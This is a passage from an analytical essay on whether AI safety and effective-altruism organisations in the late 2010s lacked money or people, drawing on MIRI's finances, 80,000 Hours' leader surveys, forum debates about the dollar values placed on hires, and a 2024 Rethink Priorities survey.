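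Some of the extra money probably did bring in more people. MIRI helped to run workshops for computer scientists and mathematicians, which led to hires at MIRI and elsewhere. But we can't tell from higher spending how many researchers MIRI added or how much progress they made. MIRI was also considering buying a new office at the time, and in late 2018 it decided to keep most of its results private by default, so outsiders could no longer judge the work for themselves. Its accounts do not appear to fit a strict version of the talent claim, in which MIRI had plenty of money and nobody to spend it on. The weaker claim that MIRI would still have preferred one more excellent researcher to the money for a salary could easily be true.

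### The groups that lacked money

While the larger organisations built up reserves, some smaller ones had almost nothing to spend. In early 2017, AI Impacts described small groups working on AI strategy, including a team at Yale, that mostly paid low salaries or none. Budgets for strategy work grew by about 20 per cent in 2016, while the field's total spending doubled. AI Impacts thought the slower growth was probably because it was harder to say what training a strategy researcher needed. If so, strategy work was short of money partly because funders did not know whom to fund.

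Other groups were in a similar position later on:

- Median Group, founded in Berkeley in 2018 to study AI strategy, spent approximately nothing in 2018 and 2019, although its members published research. It planned to spend about $170,000 in 2020.
- AI Safety Camp, which brought newcomers together for ten days to work on research they might publish, relied on volunteers to run it and was still asking for donations in 2019.
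- GCRI had one full-time researcher in 2018 and spent $140,000 that year, at a time when it was trying to grow.

All three groups had people already working on the problem, and in each case a modest sum could have paid for more of their time. These examples do not show that more money would have produced good research. A donor may have looked at any of these groups and decided its work was not strong enough. Median Group was also not asking the general public for money at the end of 2019.

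AI Impacts counted more than 50 organisations with explicit AI safety programmes in 2016. MIRI spent $1.75 million of the $6.56 million total, and the rest spent less than $100,000 each on average, so many of these programmes were probably a fraction of one person's job.

Funders that might have spread the money more widely often supported the established organisations too. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which helped the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn allocate his donations, granted about $1.6 million in the year to November 2019, including $600,000 to MIRI. The Long-Term Future Fund, which pooled donations for work on the long-run future, supported many individuals and new projects, but in 2019 its managers recommended more than a quarter of its money for major organisations. The fund had four managers, apparently all unpaid, which must have limited how many unfamiliar applicants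 they could assess.

This uneven distribution is the main reason a rising ratio of money to people cannot prove Todd's claim. Suppose a field has $4 million a year and 20 researchers, which is $200,000 each. A few years later, it has $10 million and 25 researchers, so the average has doubled to $400,000. But if one organisation holds $9 million and employs ten of the researchers, the other 15 share $1 million, or about $67,000 each. Another $60,000 would hardly matter to the rich organisation, but it might let one of the other 15 hire somebody.

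Todd's definition concerns what one more dollar or one more worker would add, and in this example that depends on who receives the dollar. The ratio is still some evidence for his claim, because it will rise if money for good work keeps growing faster than the number of people who can do it. Employers will then also build up reserves, as CHAI did. But the ratio will also rise if salaries go up, if a funder makes one very large grant to a think tank, or if funders keep supporting the organisations they already know.

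A group that nobody had time to assess could stay poor for years, however much money the field had. Todd had argued that donors can fill a funding gap quickly once somebody finds it, and a defender of the claim could infer that an uneven distribution is easy to correct. That is reasonable when donors can recognise good work, but in 2015 four of the winning teams had probably needed Amodei's help just to reach the second stage.

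## What did the leader surveys ask, and what did they find?

80,000 Hours surveyed the people who ran the organisations, as Todd had suggested in 2015, because spending figures could not show what one more researcher would have added. It ran the first three surveys itself and the fourth, in 2019, jointly with the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a nonprofit that supports the movement and organises its annual leaders' meeting, the EA Leaders Forum. Each year, the leaders said they were shorter of talent than of money, but how much shorter depended a good deal on the wording of the question.

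### Who answered

| Survey | Answers | Share of those asked | From AI safety employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | 16 organisations | Not published | 4 organisations |
| August 2017 | 38 people | 86% | 8 people |
| June 2018 | 37 people | About two-thirds | 8 people |
| Around July 2019 | 33 people | 59% | At least 7 people |

The last column counts respondents from MIRI, FHI, CSER, CHAI, OpenAI, DeepMind and AI Impacts. They made up about a fifth of each of the last three samples, and nobody from OpenAI or CHAI took part in 2017. A looser count would add the Center for Applied Rationality, which taught reasoning skills, and the Foundational Research Institute, which studied risks of extreme suffering in the future, bringing the total to 12 people in both 2017 and 2018.

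80,000 Hours never published separate constraint scores or skill rankings for the AI safety employers. Most respondents had asked for anonymity, and each employer had only one to three respondents, so a breakdown would have nearly identified them. The results therefore describe EA organisations in general.

In 2017 and 2018, 80,000 Hours collected most of the answers at the Leaders Forum and emailed people who had not attended. The 2017 response rate is slightly overstated, because 80,000 Hours sometimes replaced a person who did not answer with the next most senior colleague. Gertler (2019), in *EA Leaders Forum*, reported that by 2019 the sample included other staff as well as leaders, and that six of the 33 respondents worked at Open Philanthropy.

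The choice of organisations drew criticism as soon as the 2017 results came out. Jacy Reese of the Sentience Institute, who had taken the survey, commented under 80,000 Hours' announcement on the EA Forum. Reese grouped the respondents by their employers' work and counted 14 in work on the movement itself or on comparing causes, 12.5 in work on the long-run future, 3 in global poverty and 1.5 in animal welfare, with one person split between two groups. Reese objected to presenting these people as EA leaders in general. Robert Wiblin replied that he had looked for organisations that had full-time staff and had either helped to found the movement or had founders or current leaders who identified strongly with it.

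Reese was mainly worried about the leaders' ranking of causes, but the rule about full-time staff matters more for the question of money. By excluding projects that could not afford a full-time employee, the surveys left out the groups with the best reason to say they lacked funding. AI Safety Camp and GCRI, for example, are not among the named employers.

The surveys also left out applicants. A leader who reports a shortage of talent after turning down 50 people may have been right to reject all 50, but nobody can check this from the leader's answers. Samples remained small after the late 2010s. Rethink Priorities helped to survey a similar meeting in 2024, where 25 attendees answered, and a shorter version sent to other organisations drew seven replies.

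### How constrained the leaders felt

In 2016, 80,000 Hours used a single scale from 1 (mainly constrained by talent) to 5 (mainly constrained by funding), with 3 as neutral. The average answer was 2.1, or 1.6 when larger organisations counted for more. With only one scale, an organisation that badly needed both people and money had to give the same answer as one that needed neither.

80,000 Hours was puzzled that management teams in the same survey spent an average of 12 per cent of their time on fundraising and 9 per cent on hiring, although they said that people were the tighter constraint. It suggested that the right candidates might not exist, that the organisations might be putting too little effort into hiring, or that managers spent a lot of time keeping the staff they had. If the organisations were putting too little effort into hiring, they were causing part of the shortage themselves.

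From 2017, leaders rated the two constraints separately, from 0 to 4. The results appear in 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018), which also restated the 2017 averages slightly:

| Average score, 0 to 4 | Talent | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| 2017, as first published | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| 2017, as restated in 2018 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 2018 | 2.8 | 1.5 |

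Both scores rose in 2018. The gap either stayed at 1.3 or narrowed from 1.5 to 1.3, depending on which 2017 figures you use. Todd had expected the imbalance to grow. About 35 people answered, so changes this small mean little.

Open Philanthropy's answers can't explain most of the 2018 gap between the funding and talent scores, though as a funder it may have reported that it was not short of money. Even if all four of its respondents gave 0 for funding and 4 for talent, the other respondents would still average about 1.7 for funding and 2.6 for talent.

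Some organisations did need cash, which the averages don't show. In both years, a tenth of respondents rated their funding constraint at 3 or higher. 80,000 Hours also asked leaders to compare the value of a donation now with one in the future. In 2017 the median leader valued $100 now as much as $114 a year later, a discount rate of 14 per cent, but one leader gave a rate of 44 per cent. The highest rates came from young projects that might run out of money. In 2018, 12 of 26 leaders gave a rate above 20 per cent, although 80,000 Hours had very little confidence in these answers.

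A small extra sample in 2018 makes the scores harder to use as evidence about AI safety. To test whether its main sample was biased towards the long-run future, 80,000 Hours approached 20 people who worked at GiveWell or at charities recommended by GiveWell or Animal Charity Evaluators. Thirteen replied, and nine of them rated their organisation's constraints on a scale from 1 to 5. Their ratings averaged 3.6 for talent and 2.6 for funding. Subtracting one point to match the main sample's 0-to-4 scale gives 2.6 and 1.6, very close to the main sample's averages.

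So people working on poverty and animals, including causes Todd had regarded as short of money, described much the same balance between talent and money as the leaders. Nine people are too few to settle the question, but perhaps most managers of a charity with a fairly secure budget would say good staff are harder to find than money. 80,000 Hours had no comparison group of ordinary charities to rule this out.

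80,000 Hours said that the similar results in 2017 and 2018 gave it more confidence in the first survey. The similarity does justify a little more confidence, since people who had answered at random would probably have given different answers the second time. But 80,000 Hours had sent the second survey to the first year's participants, and it suspected that reading the earlier results had influenced some of their answers on the value of staff. The similarity mostly shows that many of the same people had not changed their minds after a year of discussing the first survey's findings.

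The 2019 scale had better definitions. In *A naive analysis on if EA is Talent constrained*, agent18 quotes the definitions of its two ends. For talent, 1 meant that an organisation could hire many outstanding candidates if it wanted to, or if it had the money or the capacity to absorb them, and 5 meant that it could not get any of the people it needed to grow. An employer with plenty of good applicants but no managers to supervise them should therefore have given a low score.

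The 2019 scores are unclear. agent18 reports 3 out of 5 for talent and 1 out of 5 for funding. The 2018 averages would be 3.8 and 2.5 on that scale, so by agent18's figures both constraints had eased a lot. But the survey's organisers found that both had changed very little, and their account is better because they had the individual answers.

### Twice the money or twice the applicants

In 2017, 80,000 Hours also asked leaders how much more good their organisation would do over the next three years if its funding doubled, or if its "quality-adjusted pool of applicants" doubled. Eighteen people answered. The median answers were 28 per cent for funding and 40 per cent for applicants. Averages weighted by organisation size were 28 and 49 per cent.

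The median is probably the better guide for AI safety, because GiveWell, which recommended mostly poverty charities, could account for a fifth of a weighted average. The answers varied widely. Doubling the funding would add only 4 per cent at the tenth percentile, so a few organisations seemed to have little use for more money, but it would add 71 per cent at the ninetieth.

In the doubling question, leaders valued extra applicants at only about 1.4 to 1.75 times as much as extra money. That is a much milder contrast than the one that made the surveys famous. The same leaders gave a median of $1 million as the sum that would make up for losing a recent senior hire for three years, which sounds as if one person was worth many salaries.

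The two answers can be consistent. Suppose an organisation has ten equally productive staff and a budget of $1 million a year. Doubling its funding for three years costs $3 million and yields 28 per cent more good. If every further doubling has the same effect, an extra $1 million over the three years yields about 11 per cent more, roughly what one member of staff contributes. A leader could therefore ask for $1 million to make up for losing an average member of staff, simply because extra money achieves so little for that organisation.

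The question about applicants was also vague, as 80,000 Hours acknowledged. Doubling the pool could mean twice as many people of the same quality, or the same number of much better people. An organisation with a fixed budget can't hire everyone in a larger pool, so it gains mostly by choosing better candidates. But an employer that couldn't assess its existing applicants would gain little from twice as many. The answers are therefore some evidence that leaders believed they could identify and use good people if more of them applied, though they may have been wrong about their own hiring.

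### The lottery question

About 60 per cent of those at the 2017 meeting filled in another questionnaire, about money for the whole movement. Respondents estimated how many times more good a well-informed donor would do with a $1 billion lottery win than with a $100 million one, if the donor had to give it all away.

An answer of 10 would mean that every dollar did equal good, and an answer of 1 would mean that the extra $900 million was useless. The median of 20 answers was 4.5 and the average was 5.1. If G(x) is the good done with x dollars, and a given percentage increase in x always has the same proportional effect, the median implies an elasticity of

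log(4.5) ÷ log(10) ≈ 0.65

One per cent more money would then do about 0.65 per cent more good. If the first $100 million does one unit of good, the next $900 million does 3.5 units, or about 0.39 units per $100 million. Returns diminish considerably, but people who thought money had become nearly useless would not have given these answers.

The leaders' other answers do not fit very well with the possible explanation that they expected causes such as AI safety to soon have all the money they could use, and the rest of the billion to go to poverty charities. The median leader in the main 2017 survey thought that a donation to a fund for the long-run future did about 20 times as much good as one to a fund for global development. If the first $100 million went to the better cause and the remaining $900 million did a twentieth as much good per dollar, the billion would be only 1.45 times as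 good as the $100 million. This argument is rough, because it combines medians from two questionnaires and assumes that the 20-fold difference would still hold after the first $100 million. But it suggests that many leaders thought the causes they favoured, including AI safety, could use a lot more money.

The median answer to the doubling question implies a lower elasticity, about 0.36. Unlike the doubling question, the lottery question set no three-year limit, and a lottery winner could also start new organisations or pay people whom the existing ones had not hired. Leaders may well have thought money was more useful to the movement as a whole than to their own organisations, and that difference would matter a great deal to an unfunded project outside the sample.

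### The skills they wanted

Leaders also picked the types of talent that their own organisation, and EA as a whole, most needed. In 80,000 Hours' 2018 survey, the question was about the next five years and respondents could pick up to six types from a list. These are the numbers of mentions for five types that appeared in both years:

| Type of talent | Own organisation, 2017 | EA as a whole, 2017 | Own organisation, 2018 | EA as a whole, 2018 |
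|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government and policy experts | 6 | 23 | 7 | 23 |
| Machine learning or AI technical expertise | 9 | 14 | 11 | 19 |
| Operations | 10 | 13 | 20 | 21 |
| Management | 15 | 18 | 20 | 17 |
| Generalist researchers | 20 | 13 | 19 | 14 |

If you think of the claim as a call for more AI researchers, it is easy to miss the demand for managers and for operations staff, who run things such as hiring, offices and budgets. Machine learning was the most relevant technical skill for AI safety, and by 2018 it ranked third among the needs of EA as a whole. That year, 11 respondents wanted machine learning expertise for their own organisation. At least three of them worked outside the AI safety employers, which had only eight respondents.

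Policy experts topped the list for EA as a whole in both years, but few leaders wanted them for their own organisation. 80,000 Hours could not tell whether the respondents wanted policy experts to work in government, at policy organisations outside the movement, or at organisations that did not yet exist. Leaders were also asked what they would need more of, which differs from what they found hard to get, so an organisation that expected to grow might pick managers even if it had several good candidates.

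The rankings changed quickly, even though the question asked about a five-year period. In 2016, when 80,000 Hours offered only six types of role, none of them in AI, seven of the 16 organisations were looking for web developers. A year later, nobody mentioned web developers as a need of EA as a whole. Operations rose to the top of the combined ranking in 2018, but by 2019 it had dropped out of the top seven needs of EA as a whole, according to agent18's table. Machine learning had slipped to sixth. Many of these skills take years to learn, so a reader could easily train for a role that was no longer ranked highly by the time they finished.

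Specific skills mattered less in leaders' accounts of what usually decided whom they hired. In 2017 the main factors were good overall judgement, general mental ability and fit with the team, and the 2018 answers were similar. The most requested type of talent in 2017 also combined good judgement with wide knowledge and an ability to work out what is important. 80,000 Hours admitted that such descriptions were "frustratingly vague" and close to saying "we want really smart people". A graduate can test her knowledge of machine learning, but she can't easily find out whether her judgement would satisfy FHI, and FHI can't tell from her CV.

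At the 2017 meeting, the people who answered the lottery question also said where the movement lost the most potential between people first hearing of EA and doing important work full-time. They thought the main bottleneck was moving people who were already involved into the most valuable work, and then helping them achieve more there, for example through better training, rather than reaching new people. The answers in 80,000 Hours' 2018 survey were almost identical. These leaders were judging the whole movement, but their view fits poorly with Todd's 2015 explanation that few people were interested in AI safety research, because they thought plenty of people were interested in the movement's work but too few went on to do it.

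## What did the dollar values placed on staff measure?

In 2017 and 2018, 80,000 Hours asked the leaders to put a dollar value on their recent hires. The median answers were hundreds of thousands of dollars for a junior hire and a million or more for a senior one. The sum a leader names depends on more than how useful the person is, and most of the answers were not about AI safety in particular, so they test Todd's claim less directly than they seem to.

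### The questions and the answers

In 2017, 80,000 Hours asked leaders to imagine a typical recent hire "not having been available for you or anyone to hire" for a further three years. The leaders then said how much compensation they would have needed, on the day they answered, to be indifferent to this. In 2018, 80,000 Hours asked instead about "that person having to stop working for you or anyone" for the next three years.

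Under the 2017 wording, a leader imagines that the person started three years late. The organisation might have hired somebody else in the meantime, and would not yet have spent any time training the latecomer. Under the 2018 wording, the organisation loses a colleague who already knows the work, which should produce higher answers. Both medians did rise, but there were too few answers to tell whether the wording was the reason.

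| | Senior hire, 2017 | Senior hire, 2018 | Junior hire, 2017 | Junior hire, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 24 | 27 | 23 | 26 |
| 10th percentile | $500,000 | $380,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| Median | $1 million | $3 million | $250,000 | $450,000 |
| Mean | $8.2 million | $7.4 million | $1.3 million | $1.05 million |
| 90th percentile | $19 million | $20 million | $1 million | $3.21 million |

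Typical senior roles were director of operations, director of research and chief executive. Typical junior roles were research assistant, events organiser, administrator and web developer.

The 2017 means in the table are the ones 80,000 Hours published a year later. Its original report gave means of $7.6 million for a senior hire and $1.2 million for a junior one. It also gave a senior mean of $3.6 million that excluded one very large answer, though it said the answer was not an error. With 24 respondents, the two senior means imply that this answer was about $100 million, more than the other 23 combined.

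One answer alone cannot explain the high mean for senior hires in 2018, because nine of the 27 leaders named $10 million or more. Few organisations in this circle could have paid such sums. MIRI, CHAI, Ought and GCRI together spent less than $10 million that year. The leaders were stating how much in extra donations they would give up for a senior hire, and 80,000 Hours noted that they would have answered differently if it had asked what they would pay out of their existing budgets.

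Spread evenly over three years, the senior medians come to about $333,000 a year in 2017 and $1 million a year in 2018. The junior medians come to about $83,000 and $150,000. The true yearly equivalents are slightly higher, since the leaders would have received all the money at the start.

The junior figures are less dramatic than they look, and their meaning depends on whether leaders remembered that losing someone also saves a salary. Suppose the salary is $70,000. If a leader subtracted it and still asked for $83,000 a year, they thought the person's work was worth about $153,000, or 2.2 times the salary. If they forgot to subtract it, they thought the work was worth $83,000, or 1.2 times the salary. By Todd's definition, the first case is a moderate talent constraint and the second is hardly any. The senior figures for 2018 are high either way, since $1 million a year is ten times a salary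 of $100,000.

### The values for AI roles

Only one question in 2018 produced figures for AI work specifically. 80,000 Hours asked how much Open Philanthropy should be willing to pay to add someone to the community immediately who was able to get a particular job. Eighteen people answered:

| The person could get a job in | 10th percentile | Median | Mean | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
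| Technical AI safety research at OpenAI, DeepMind or MIRI | $350,000 | $2.5 million | $3.29 million | $8.2 million |
| AI strategy research at OpenAI, DeepMind or FHI | $190,000 | $1.43 million | $3.95 million | $10 million |
| An AI-related post as a senior security staffer in the US government | $450,000 | $2.5 million | $11.83 million | $21.5 million |

80,000 Hours published the results without the label for the government post, but the order of the jobs in the question shows which figures belong to it. The median for a policy researcher working on catastrophic biological risks was $950,000, so these leaders thought people who could do AI work were especially valuable. Most of the leaders were judging jobs at organisations they did not run.

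The AI values cover a whole career, whereas the hire values cover three years. Over a 30-year career, $2.5 million is about $83,000 a year, the same as the 2017 median for a junior hire. But in answer to another question, the median leader valued a good hire arriving when they did as much as two people of the same ability arriving two years later, which implies a discount rate of 41 per cent a year. At that rate, nearly two thirds of the value of a long career comes in its first three years, so $2.5 million for the career corresponds to about $1.6 million for three years. 80,000 Hours warned strongly against relying on the discount rates, partly because some respondents said their organisation had no use for a second person with the same skills.

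A more serious problem is that respondents had to guess what Open Philanthropy would otherwise do with the money. Some may have assumed that it would make fewer grants that year for the long-run future, and others that it would cut its least valuable spending, perhaps on global health 30 years later. The median answers elsewhere in the survey imply that a donation for the long-run future did about 33 times as much good as one for global development. A respondent who thought a safety researcher was worth $100,000 of that year's long-run grants could answer either $100,000 or $3.3 million. This difference is larger than the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles for technical researchers, so respondents who agreed about the researchers could still have given answers that far apart.

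The question also assumed that the person could already get the job. On the median answer, a mathematics graduate with a 5 per cent chance of becoming a researcher whom MIRI or DeepMind would hire is worth about $125,000 to the funder, before subtracting the cost of finding out whether she would become one. That is still a lot of money, but a graduate who read only the headline figure would have overestimated her own value to the funder.

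### Valuing people after they have worked out

Readers soon asked why organisations that valued staff so highly were hiring slowly and turning away applicants who seemed qualified. Three days after announcing the 2018 results, 80,000 Hours replied on the EA Forum in *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value* (80000_Hours, 2018). Its main explanation was that leaders had put dollar values on people they had already hired. The organisations had found and trained these people and learned to trust them. They would still have to do all of this with a new hire, who might not work out.

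Some invented numbers show how far apart the two values can be. Suppose a good junior hire is worth $450,000 over three years, the 2018 median. One new hire in three turns out badly and does $100,000 of net harm, and finding and training each one takes senior staff time worth $150,000. The expected value of a new hire is then

(2/3 × $450,000) − (1/3 × $100,000) − $150,000 ≈ $117,000

A leader could honestly value a current employee at $450,000 and still see little reason to advertise another post. The survey answers also mostly leave out bad hires, because a leader asked about a typical recent hire is unlikely to think of someone who left after a failed trial.

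The staff member who wrote the question defended the choice at first. He argued that people can say how they feel about a colleague today more reliably than they can remember what they expected months earlier, and that forecasting a future hire's value is harder still. But he conceded that the framing was "probably a mistake", because the values before and after hiring differ much more than most readers realised.

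80,000 Hours still thought the figures were most relevant to someone choosing between a job offer and earning to give. Alex, who posts on the forum as AGB and had helped to recruit for an organisation outside the movement, disagreed. He argued that an employer making an offer has paid for selection but still has to train the person and build trust, which in his experience cost far more. 80,000 Hours replied that about half the costs had already been incurred by then, depending on whether the candidate had done a trial.

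AGB's other, more damaging objection was that every reason why hiring is expensive is also a reason to donate instead, since a donor takes up no manager's time. 80,000 Hours answered that this made no difference if the donation paid for a new member of staff, because somebody would have to find and train that person too. AGB agreed, but did not think extra donations were being used that way. If an organisation can only grow so fast, more money will tend to go on higher salaries, advertising or grants to others. He thought this was closer to what had happened at 80,000 Hours and CEA over the previous 18 months.

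Someone else from 80,000 Hours then offered a simple model in which an organisation spends $1 million a year and does $10 million of good, and one more hire would add $1 million of good. That is only a 10 per cent improvement, so managers may have better uses for their time than hiring, even though the hire would do more good by joining than by earning to give. AGB replied that you have to subtract the good the managers would otherwise have done. If they could have produced $950,000 of good in the same hours, the hire adds only $50,000, and an applicant who could have donated $100,000 should have donated instead.

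80,000 Hours broadly agreed with this, but pointed out that if you subtract every opportunity cost, every action except the best has a value of zero or less. AGB replied that he was subtracting only the managers' time. An applicant needs to know this cost to compare a job with a donation, and it is unclear from the survey answers whether leaders had included it.

### The value of an extra dollar

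A stated hire value is a ratio, much like Todd's:

stated hire value = good lost without the person ÷ good done by one extra dollar

Here the extra dollar goes to the leader's own organisation. Suppose a researcher does 30 units of good over three years, after all costs. If an extra $1 million would do 100 units of good at the organisation, its leader should ask for $300,000 for the researcher. At a second organisation with large reserves and a generous funder, another $1 million would do only 10 units, so its leader should ask for $3 million for an identical researcher. A leader with no use for extra money could name any sum, which may explain one respondent's answer of $100 million.

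Now suppose a reader of the survey could either be that researcher at the second organisation or earn to give and donate $400,000 over the same three years. Giving the $400,000 to the first organisation would do 40 units of good, more than the reader would do as a researcher, even though the $3 million figure seems to favour the research job. In AI safety, it could likewise matter a great deal whether a donation went to CHAI, which had reserves, or to Median Group.

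In May 2019, 80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much* gave four possible explanations for the figures: easy fundraising, mistaken estimates, large differences between candidates, and the cost of repeating a hiring process. Leaders could in theory have corrected for easy fundraising by imagining that their organisation would give away any money it didn't need. The leader with large reserves would then also have asked for only $300,000. 80,000 Hours doubted that many had considered this, because it had asked them to weigh a hire against money for their own organisation. It said that if easy fundraising was the main explanation, the figures were very poor evidence of how much donors and staff should value direct work.

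### How different the candidates are

Some hires may also really have been worth millions. 80,000 Hours gave the example of GiveWell, which had about 25 employees and directed around $100 million a year to charities. A hire who made GiveWell's recommendations 2 per cent better would be worth $2 million a year, or $6 million over three years. 80,000 Hours supposed that managing this person might cost as much as $1 million a year and that the salary was under $100,000. Subtracting those costs leaves about $2.7 million over the three years.

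This example shows that the dollar values placed on senior staff are not absurd. But GiveWell's staff influence a large amount of other people's donations, so a small improvement in their judgement has an obvious dollar value. A mathematician at MIRI doesn't have that influence. Her work might matter much more than GiveWell's or not at all, so a leader who values it at $3 million is mostly expressing a view about AI risk.

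80,000 Hours also argued that an employer who takes only the top one or two people from a pool should expect large gaps between the best candidates. Among 100 people with normally distributed heights, the gap between the tallest and the second tallest is about the same as the gap between the 36th and the 50th. Researchers' output is probably much more unequal than height, and some people who have studied productivity claim that it varies a hundredfold. But much of this difference becomes clear only after people have done the work, so an employer choosing between two applicants can act only on the part it can predict. A leader valuing a past hire already knows how the hire turned out.

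Fixed costs make the differences between candidates more extreme. In 80,000 Hours' example, each hire takes up a tenth of a manager's time, worth $100,000 a year:

| Candidate | Output per year | Management time | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $150,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| B | $110,000 | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| C | $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 |

A produces only 36 per cent more than B but adds five times as much value after costs are subtracted, and the organisation gains nothing by hiring C. This explains well why an employer might turn away a capable applicant, but it doesn't explain the high stated hire values well, because subtracting a cost makes every figure smaller. It also leaves the gap between A and B unchanged at $40,000 a year.

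The example also values a manager's full working year at $1 million, the 2018 median for a senior hire. If senior staff are worth that much, supervising junior staff is very expensive. A leader who valued a junior hire at $150,000 a year but forgot the cost of management should have said $50,000. 80,000 Hours thought this cost would be easy to forget.

### What happens to the runner-up

Leaders also had to decide for themselves who, if anyone, would fill the gap. AGB worked through the consequences in an October 2018 comment on *Survey of EA org leaders* (80000_Hours, 2018), the forum post announcing the survey results. He imagined an organisation with two candidates. After all costs, A would generate $500,000 of value a year and B $400,000. The organisation would gain only $100,000 a year from A's application, since it would otherwise have hired B.

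But if A gets the job, B is free to do something else. Call the value of that v, and call the amount A could donate by earning to give e. If A takes the job, the world gets $500,000 + v. If A earns to give, B takes the job and the world gets $400,000 + e. A should therefore take the job whenever

e < $100,000 + v

If B would find equally useful work, v is $400,000, and A should take the job unless A could donate more than $500,000 a year. If B would do nothing useful, v is zero and the threshold falls to $100,000. If B would keep an ordinary job and donate $50,000, the threshold is $150,000.

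AGB thought that people in the movement usually assumed B would find something almost as good. On that assumption, the movement should want A's application far more than the employer does, and 80,000 Hours could reasonably urge people towards jobs even if the employers would not pay much for another applicant.

AGB no longer believed the assumption by the time he wrote. He thought there was a more than 50 per cent chance that B would either spend a long time out of work or keep an existing job and donate much less than the sums leaders talked about. If the chance is exactly 50 per cent, and v is $50,000 in the bad outcome and $400,000 in the good one, v averages $225,000 and A's threshold is $325,000.

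He had changed his mind because he saw many more people in the movement who could not find suitable work, including some who seemed very able but could not get even a junior job. His evidence was partly private, so readers could not check it. Another commenter, who recruited for Rethink Priorities, suggested that the movement had almost returned to its original way of valuing candidates. People had first counted only how much better a candidate was than the next applicant, as MacAskill did with Sophie, and had later counted the candidate's full value. With so many applicants unable to find a post, the first method might have been closer to the truth. AGB agreed with this summary.

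The survey answers mix these cases. A leader who expected to replace A with B would ask for $100,000 a year plus the cost of hiring, while one who expected the job to stay empty would ask for $500,000. Both also had to assume that A would do no work for anyone for three years. A real candidate who turns down a job at FHI can do research somewhere else, or earn money and donate it, so even an accurate answer would overstate what the world loses.

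### 80,000 Hours' defence and the genie

80,000 Hours warned its readers about the figures in both years, but in both reports it also told them that one of these jobs was "likely your highest-impact option" if they were a good fit.

80,000 Hours defended the figures by saying that better data was hard to get, that leaders had consistently given high answers, and that people had widely discussed and largely accepted the 2017 results. The last point is weak because many of those people belonged to the same small circle as the respondents. The consistency does show that the high figures didn't come from just one or two eccentric leaders.

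By May 2019, 80,000 Hours thought mistakes were probably pushing the estimates up. Most respondents seemed to have answered after a couple of minutes' thought. They might have been overconfident about their own organisations, and losing a colleague is easier to picture than all the ways of adapting or of using several million dollars. Leaders might also have given figures that were too low because they felt uncomfortable naming sums that could put off donors, or forgot that a junior hire may become a manager and make further hiring possible.

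On balance, 80,000 Hours took the results as evidence that leaders thought recent hires were plausibly worth more each year than a six-figure donation to the same organisation. That is well below the $1 million a year implied by the 2018 median for senior hires. 80,000 Hours advised against relying on the numbers when making career decisions.

It said the dollar values had some relevance for recent hires who might quit in order to fund their employer. For anyone choosing between a job and donating to the same organisation, a very high figure was a reason to consider donating instead to a project that needed the money more. It also said that if the cost of hiring explained much of the value of existing staff, then vetting was a key bottleneck for the movement. In that case, the surveys would have reported a bottleneck in bringing people in as a shortage of talent.

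80,000 Hours drafted a replacement question but had not yet tested it. In the scenario, a leader is about to make a junior or senior hire when a genie offers two options. The genie can create a new applicant who is better than the next best one by the same percentage as the leader's last hire seemed to be during selection. This person will live a normal life and may later do useful work elsewhere. Alternatively, the genie can distribute a sum of money among any organisations or people the leader names. The leader says what sum would make the two options equally good.

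This version of the question removes several of the problems. The leader values someone who has not started work, compares that person with the runner-up, and can send the money wherever it would do the most good. Both offers are also gains, whereas the earlier questions compared losing staff with gaining money, and people often weigh losses and gains differently. But the question is much harder to answer from intuition, as 80,000 Hours acknowledged, and few leaders would already have an opinion about a person created out of thin air.

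Jon Behar, a commenter on the 80,000 Hours post, proposed the simpler approach of asking leaders how hard they found it to fill jobs and how the pay they offered compared with what staff could earn elsewhere. Leaders would know the answers because organisations have to decide what to pay anyway, and the answers could be checked against market wages. These answers would show how much employers had done to attract a hire, though not how much good the hire does.

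### Separate questions in 2024

Rethink Priorities later separated some of the things that 80,000 Hours had combined. The 25 people in its 2024 survey were attending the Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting for those who run community-building organisations and projects. They valued their first choice in a typical hiring round against their second choice, and then against leaving the post empty. They also said how much money a major funder would have to gain to make up for the movement missing out on someone with the same potential as a typical hire. The mean answers were:

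| Comparison | Junior | Senior |
|---|---|---|
| First choice instead of the runner-up | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| First choice instead of an empty post | $272,222 | $1.45 million |
| A similar person joining the movement, or not | $2.04 million | $7.31 million |

These figures are means, so they should be compared with the earlier means rather than the medians. In 2018, leaders asked for a mean of $1.05 million for a junior hire and $7.4 million for a senior one. The 2024 means for an empty post are about a quarter of that sum for a junior hire and a fifth for a senior one, and the means for hiring the runner-up are less than a tenth. This does not show that hires had become less valuable, because different people answered in 2024 and Rethink Priorities did not specify how long the post would stay empty. It does suggest that the 2018 figures were high largely because the question described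 losing a trained colleague for three years with no replacement.

For the median respondent, leaving a junior post empty was about five times as bad as having to hire the runner-up. AGB's invented candidates have a ratio of exactly five, $500,000 to $100,000. The median respondent valued a junior runner-up at $95,000, which Rethink Priorities thought might be close to the cost of making a hire. If so, even a perfectly capable runner-up would often not be worth hiring in addition to the first choice.

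The values for someone joining the movement are the closest match to the 2018 question about AI roles, since both cover a lifetime and involve a large funder's money. The 2018 mean for a technical safety researcher was $3.29 million, which falls between the 2024 means for junior and senior people in general. Rethink Priorities inferred that a project that recruited one such junior person a year would seem to justify a $2 million annual budget. That depends on the recruit finding work that fulfils this potential, and AGB had come to doubt that recruits would find it.

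Respondents had 30 minutes for the whole survey, and some commented that they had felt rushed. One was especially cautious about the values placed on staff, because it is hard to come up with such numbers in minutes. Someone replying for Rethink Priorities noted that leaders had given very high values under several different wordings over the years. They suggested that if those values were misleading, the cause was more likely to be some pressure to give high answers than confusion about the questions, and rewording the question would do little to fix that.

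Rethink Priorities also asked how large a one-year grant each organisation could use before its extra spending became less than half as cost-effective as its current spending. The median answer was $5 million, the mean was $7.84 million, and the answers totalled $86.25 million. Five organisations in the smaller survey outside the meeting gave a median of $1 million. These were mostly not AI safety groups, and their finances may have changed considerably since 2018. But leaders who could use another $5 million well had a much better reason to name modest sums for a hire than leaders six years earlier, who may have had little use for the hypothetical money.

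## Why did organisations not raise pay or hire faster?

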